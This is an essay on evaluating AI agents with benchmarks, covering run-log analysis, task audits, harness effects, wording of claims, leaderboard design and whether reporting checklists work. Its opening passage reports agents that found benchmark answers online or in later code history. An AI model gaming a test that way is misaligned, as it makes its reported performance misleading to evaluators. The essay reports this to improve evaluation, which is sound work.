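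Run logs record each input, action and result, so they can reveal settings that nobody thought to list. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects errors that a pass rate would have hidden. Web agents had opened the benchmark's own dataset online, cybersecurity agents had found the answers in blog posts, and coding agents had read later versions of the code in a project's history. Other errors lowered scores, such as a grading bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one set of tasks by 16%. The paper's own study of the airline tasks in TAU-bench found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused leading agents' performance to be understated by nearly 50% on a measure that requires success on all five attempts.

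These cases are good evidence that logs expose errors in both directions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that analysing logs costs far less than running more evaluations, and several leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish their logs. But someone still has to read the logs or check the work of a language model that does. Publishing logs can also expose private tasks to developers who might train on those tasks.

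### Auditing the benchmark

Full details of the harness and budget do not help much if the tasks are faulty. Ganhotra therefore wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail describing how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also publish a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, advertised GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", which no outsider can check.

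OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) both lacked the labels for individual tasks that such a trail would need.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) reports a fuller audit, which used software to find tests that depend on a name, file path or message missing from the task description. Of the 98 graded stages of software development in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 had a test that required a name or path an agent could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. When Ding removed the affected tests, scores changed within individual projects but the leaderboard's ranking stayed the same. The scores were therefore a poor measure of programming skill, but the comparison between agents was more reliable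 than the faults suggested.

Ding published the corrected lists, so others can repeat the calculation. On cases held back for checking, about one in nine of the problems the software flagged was a false alarm, and it missed about one in fourteen real problems. In four other benchmarks, the frequency of hidden requirements seemed to depend on how people had built the tasks. At least a third of the tasks had them when the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary, and almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

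Prevention is therefore possible at the design stage, and Bean and colleagues aimed their eight recommendations there. They advise benchmark makers to define the skill, measure only that skill, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks into training data, compare models with statistical tests, analyse errors and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the skill. Following these recommendations takes much more work than filling in a form, because it means collecting better tasks. It also addresses the error of generalising from "these 500 tasks" to "software repair", which no description of the harness can fix.

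Official guidance covers some of the same ground. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). Princeton University researchers asked the agency to make reliability, meaning dependable performance, an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy. When an international network of government institutes completed its own guidance in July 2026, it still linked to NIST's first draft.

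*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates two kinds of standardisation. Evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a model's results with a poorly suited prompt are little evidence of what it could do with a better one. Evaluators who tune the prompts should record each change and its effect. This advice is sensible, but the document does not cover agent evaluations, for which it refers readers elsewhere, or the interpretation of results, the stage at which a conditional result becomes a general claim.

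### Wording the claim

Zhu and colleagues offer a sentence template for each kind of comparison. For models, it is "Under the declared reference configuration, model A outperformed model B". For complete systems, the template replaces "model" with "agent system" and the reference configuration with the outside rules. For stability, it gives the range of scores across the declared conditions. These templates are more useful with the actual conditions filled in, since few newspaper readers will look up a "declared reference configuration". The examples below use results from Li and colleagues and from Anthropic.

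| Comparison | Example |
|---|---|
| Models in one harness | In the PI harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 38 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 19. |
| Complete systems | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 37.3%. |
| Stability across harnesses | Across four harnesses, Astra's lead over Opus 5 on the 63 tasks ranged from −7.9 to +30.2 points. |

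A headline writer with only the PI result might write "GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 at command-line work". A conditional headline, "GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 on command-line tasks in three of four harnesses", is five words longer. The first paragraph could explain that each model attempted each task once in each harness, that Astra led by 13 to 30 points in three harnesses, and that Opus led by 8 points in the fourth, a gap small enough to be chance.

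Some institutions already require authors to consider the scope of their claims. On the NeurIPS conference's checklist, for example, authors state whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines, claims should also reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Answering takes a few minutes, but authors are judging their own claims, and most people who overgeneralise presumably don't realise it. Companies' launch posts, which contain many of the broadest claims, don't go through this process.

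*Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017), a more demanding proposal from psychology, recommends that every empirical paper include a statement of which people, materials and procedures the authors expect the finding to apply to, and why. Unlike a list of limitations, this statement commits the authors to a prediction. In a benchmark paper, they might write, "We expect A to keep its lead in other harnesses that allow at least 100 steps. We do not know whether it would lead with fewer, because A often uses its last steps to correct mistakes" (an invented example). Finding B ahead in a 200-step harness would refute this prediction, but finding it ahead at 30 steps would not.

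Publishers can caution readers about how to interpret the results of a whole programme of tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned against overinterpreting the programme's early results, because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks.

### Designing the test to fit the claim

Better wording can narrow a claim until the evidence supports it. The alternative is to collect enough evidence for the broader claim.

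Running every model in the same locked harness prevents a better-engineered product from being mistaken for a better model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models this way on 100 programming tasks, with five runs each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a lead that Pigott reports as not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%. The other three models scored 32% to 34% and were statistically indistinguishable.

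Two conditions still limit what this shows about the models. The harness gave each model its own provider's tool interface, so the set-up was not the same for all of them. That may be fairer than forcing an unfamiliar interface on some models, but it makes it less clear whether the interface counts as part of what is being tested. Pigott also chose the final tasks because they were hard for current leading models. If some of the tested models were used to judge difficulty, choosing tasks they failed would tend to lower their scores relative to the others'.

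A grid of models and harnesses can show whether a lead depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models in two meaningfully different harnesses, with the tasks, time limits and grading held constant. They recommend that evaluators report how much scores vary across models and across harnesses, how often the ranking reverses, and a statistic called partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

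Each $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations. The interaction is the part of the scores that depends on which model is paired with which harness, and the error is what remains unexplained. A value near 1 means the pairing effects are large compared with the error.

This statistic can make the evidence that a harness reorders models look stronger than it is. It is high, about 0.92, when calculated from the run totals in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with three closely matched models. But the error term then reflects only the small differences between two runs of the same 100 tasks, and omits the chance variation from which tasks were sampled. Zhang and colleagues caution that the statistic tends to be high in small grids and that a large value does not imply a reversal, so they would publish it with the number of reversals. Calculating it from the results for individual tasks would also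 be better.

The smallest grid is affordable with moderately priced models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the runs of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 in the improved and full harnesses cost about $80. However, a grid this small reliably detects only large effects. With 100 tasks, the lead in each harness might again have a standard error of about 3.9 points. If chance affects the two leads independently, the standard error of the change between them is $3.9 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 5.5 points, and the change would have to be about 15 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. The test could catch a collapse like o3's fall to zero on software repair, but would probably miss the reversal of a three-point lead.

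Reruns address only leads that come from a lucky run, and they multiply the cost by the number of runs. If an evaluator can afford only four runs of each model, the best way to use them therefore depends on the claim they are meant to support. Using all four in one harness gives a more reliable result for that harness. For a claim about the models themselves, it is better to do one run in each of four harnesses, provided that nobody interprets any one harness's result on its own.

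An evaluator can sometimes get scores at several token budgets from a single run. If the agent works under a generous limit and the log records how many tokens it had used when it reached each solution, the evaluator can count the tasks solved within any lower limit. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, so it fails for agents that can see how much budget remains and plan accordingly.

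### Presenting the results

A leaderboard's layout can discourage false comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend separate tracks for models in a reference harness and for complete systems, with stability results shown in each track. A developer with an excellent harness could then top the systems track without appearing to have the best model. This takes little extra work for a leaderboard that already has both kinds of result, as ARC Prize does.

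Ranks can also be given as ranges to show uncertainty. On Pigott's benchmark, the top two models could both be ranked "1–2" and the last three "5–7". This discourages treating any difference in score as a difference in quality. It takes little extra work if the evaluator has results for each task, and better statistical methods can sometimes narrow the ranges without further runs. NIST demonstrated such a method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

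Tables should list cost beside the score because a buyer's choice often depends on cost. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher in PI than in DeepSeek Harness, at about a quarter of the cost. Developers change their prices, so a table should give the date and the number of tokens as well as the dollar cost.

When a benchmark changes version, Zhu and colleagues advise rerunning a few *anchor* models on both versions. Suppose three anchors scored 60, 50 and 40 on the old version (invented numbers). If they score 50, 41 and 30 on the new one, the test has become about ten points harder for all three, and the publisher can present the two versions as a linked series. If they score 50, 32 and 39, the new version has changed the order, and new results should not go into the old ranking. Without anchors, readers cannot tell whether a new model's low score reflects the model or the harder test. The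 practice requires a few additional runs and becomes impossible once a developer has withdrawn the old models.

### Objections to shared harnesses and grids

A shared harness may favour some models. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on Terminal-Bench in which a harness tuned around one model produced a lower score with another, and Epoch AI acknowledged this kind of problem when it recommended mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. Zhu and colleagues reply that a reference harness need not be neutral as long as the evaluator describes it and limits the claim to that harness. They also advise against a reference harness that is a commercial product built around one company's model, because the test may then measure how compatible other models are with that product.

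That reply works better for the careful claim than for the ranking, which people will still read as a list of the best models. Using several harnesses is a stronger remedy. In the worked example of Hardy and colleagues' formula, going from one harness to four raised the reliability of a model ranking from 0.53 to 0.81.

Standard harnesses might also slow the development of better ones, since improving the harness earns no credit on a leaderboard that fixes it. Separate tracks would largely avoid this problem, because researchers could still compete on memory, planning and error recovery in the systems track while the models track kept a fixed harness. Zhang and colleagues put disclosure ahead of uniformity because they doubt that companies would ever agree on one harness when it is part of the product they compete on.

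The objection about expense is harder to dismiss. A small grid with cheap models costs less than $100, but Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 with mostly one run per task, and a full grid with reruns would multiply that figure. Shortened benchmarks cost less but are less likely to detect small differences. A sensible compromise would be to run the main ranking in one harness and test only the closest or most important leads in others. Establishing the direction of a 30-point lead probably doesn't require four harnesses, but a company that advertises a two-point lead could reasonably pay to show that it holds in more than one.

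Disclosure has a further weakness, which Zhang and colleagues list as an open question. A developer can try ten harnesses, publish the best result and describe that harness on the card completely and accurately, but the selection would still raise the score. It would help if developers reported how many harnesses they tried, or chose one before the test, but outsiders can rarely verify either.

### Whether reporting rules change what authors do

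There is some evidence that checklists lead to fuller reporting. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that after NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. But the conference introduced a policy encouraging code submission at the same time, so the checklist may account for little of the increase.

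In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) examined 10,405 responses to a reproducibility checklist used by language-processing conferences. They found signs that authors reported more about how much computing they used, their settings and their summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. But reporting habits in the field were changing anyway, and authors filled in the responses themselves, so the study does not establish how much of the increase the checklist caused.

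The evidence from medical and biological journals is stronger but mixed. Hair and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial in which some animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE* had to include a completed reporting checklist and others did not. No paper in either group met the full guidelines. The Nature journals had better results with a mandatory checklist for life-science papers. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) found that the share of their animal studies reporting all of four basic safeguards against bias rose from none to about one in six, while similar papers from other publishers hardly changed. This comparison was not randomised, and most of the Nature papers still did not report all four safeguards. One plausible reason for the difference between the two checklists is how firmly editors enforced them, which would suggest that voluntary schemes are less effective.

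Nobody has yet tested the effect of the VERSIO-AI checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but in a before-and-after comparison, an existing trend could easily look like an effect of the checklist. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting had already risen from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that linking a change to the checklist would require a separate study. Journals could run one by requiring the core items from a random half of submissions.

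Disclosure can also decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models and practices. The average score rose from 37 to 58, partly because companies gave the researchers information they had not published before, so public scoring may have encouraged disclosure for a time. The average then fell to 40, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report for 2026, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. The latest Transparency Index also revised its criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't reliably measure a decline in openness. Scoring the same companies under both sets of criteria would provide anchors for comparing the results.

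### Whether wording changes what reaches readers

The best evidence about wording comes from health news. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, with cautious wording for studies that had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions and a fourth received neither. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

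| Outcome | With and without the suggested change, as assigned | With and without the change, by the release's actual wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News included the statement about causality | 15% and 10% | 20% and 0% |
| Release with matched claims received news coverage | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60% |

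The first column compares the releases as randomly assigned and shows small effects, with only the effect on headlines statistically significant. Press offices could decline the suggestions, and many releases in the comparison group were cautious anyway, so the groups differed less than the researchers had intended. The second column shows much larger differences, but releases that ended up with careful wording may have differed in other ways too. Together, the results suggest that news stories tend to follow the release. There was also no sign that releases lost coverage when their claims matched the evidence, though concern about losing coverage is a common reason for leaving caution out.

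The last column also shows that only a fifth of news stories repeated the statement about causality, even when the release contained it. Careful wording in the headline and main claim reached the news far more often. This suggests that it is better to name a benchmark's harness in the same sentence as the score than in a footnote. "Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's" is harder to shorten misleadingly than "Astra scored 99.9%" with a note below.

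Health press releases are an imperfect guide to AI launches. The press offices in the trial had volunteered, whereas a company selling a model has a financial interest in the broader claim. The trial also concerned the difference between cause and correlation, which health journalists may understand better than the difference between a model and its harness. Finally, the trial measured what journalists wrote, not what readers concluded.

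*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott et al., 2019) found that caveats made readers more cautious about a result. Together with the experiments on generic sentences, this finding supports using visible caveats and qualified sentences, but the evidence covers only psychology and health findings.

Displaying uncertainty does not always help. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) found that people who saw error bars showing the uncertainty in an average overestimated the effect of a treatment, compared with people who saw error bars showing how much individual outcomes varied. A leaderboard with narrow error bars around two models' average scores could similarly lead a buyer to expect the leader to win on nearly every task. Reporting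 how often each model solves a task that the other fails might give buyers a better idea of the difference, but that also needs testing.

Logs, task audits, grids and reruns have exposed false scores and fragile leads, so they help evaluators reach better conclusions. Checklists, Harness Cards and constraints on generality make checking possible, but no study appears to have tested whether these practices, or separate tracks and tied ranks, change which model people believe is better.

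An experiment could test several of these practices at modest cost. Researchers could show people the same two models' results as a plain ranking, a ranking with a footnote on the harness, tied ranks, or a sentence that names the harness. They could ask how likely the leader is to stay ahead in a different harness, and compare the answers with how often such leads held in existing grids. Including journalists and software buyers would show whether people who repeat rankings or spend money based on them respond as other readers do.
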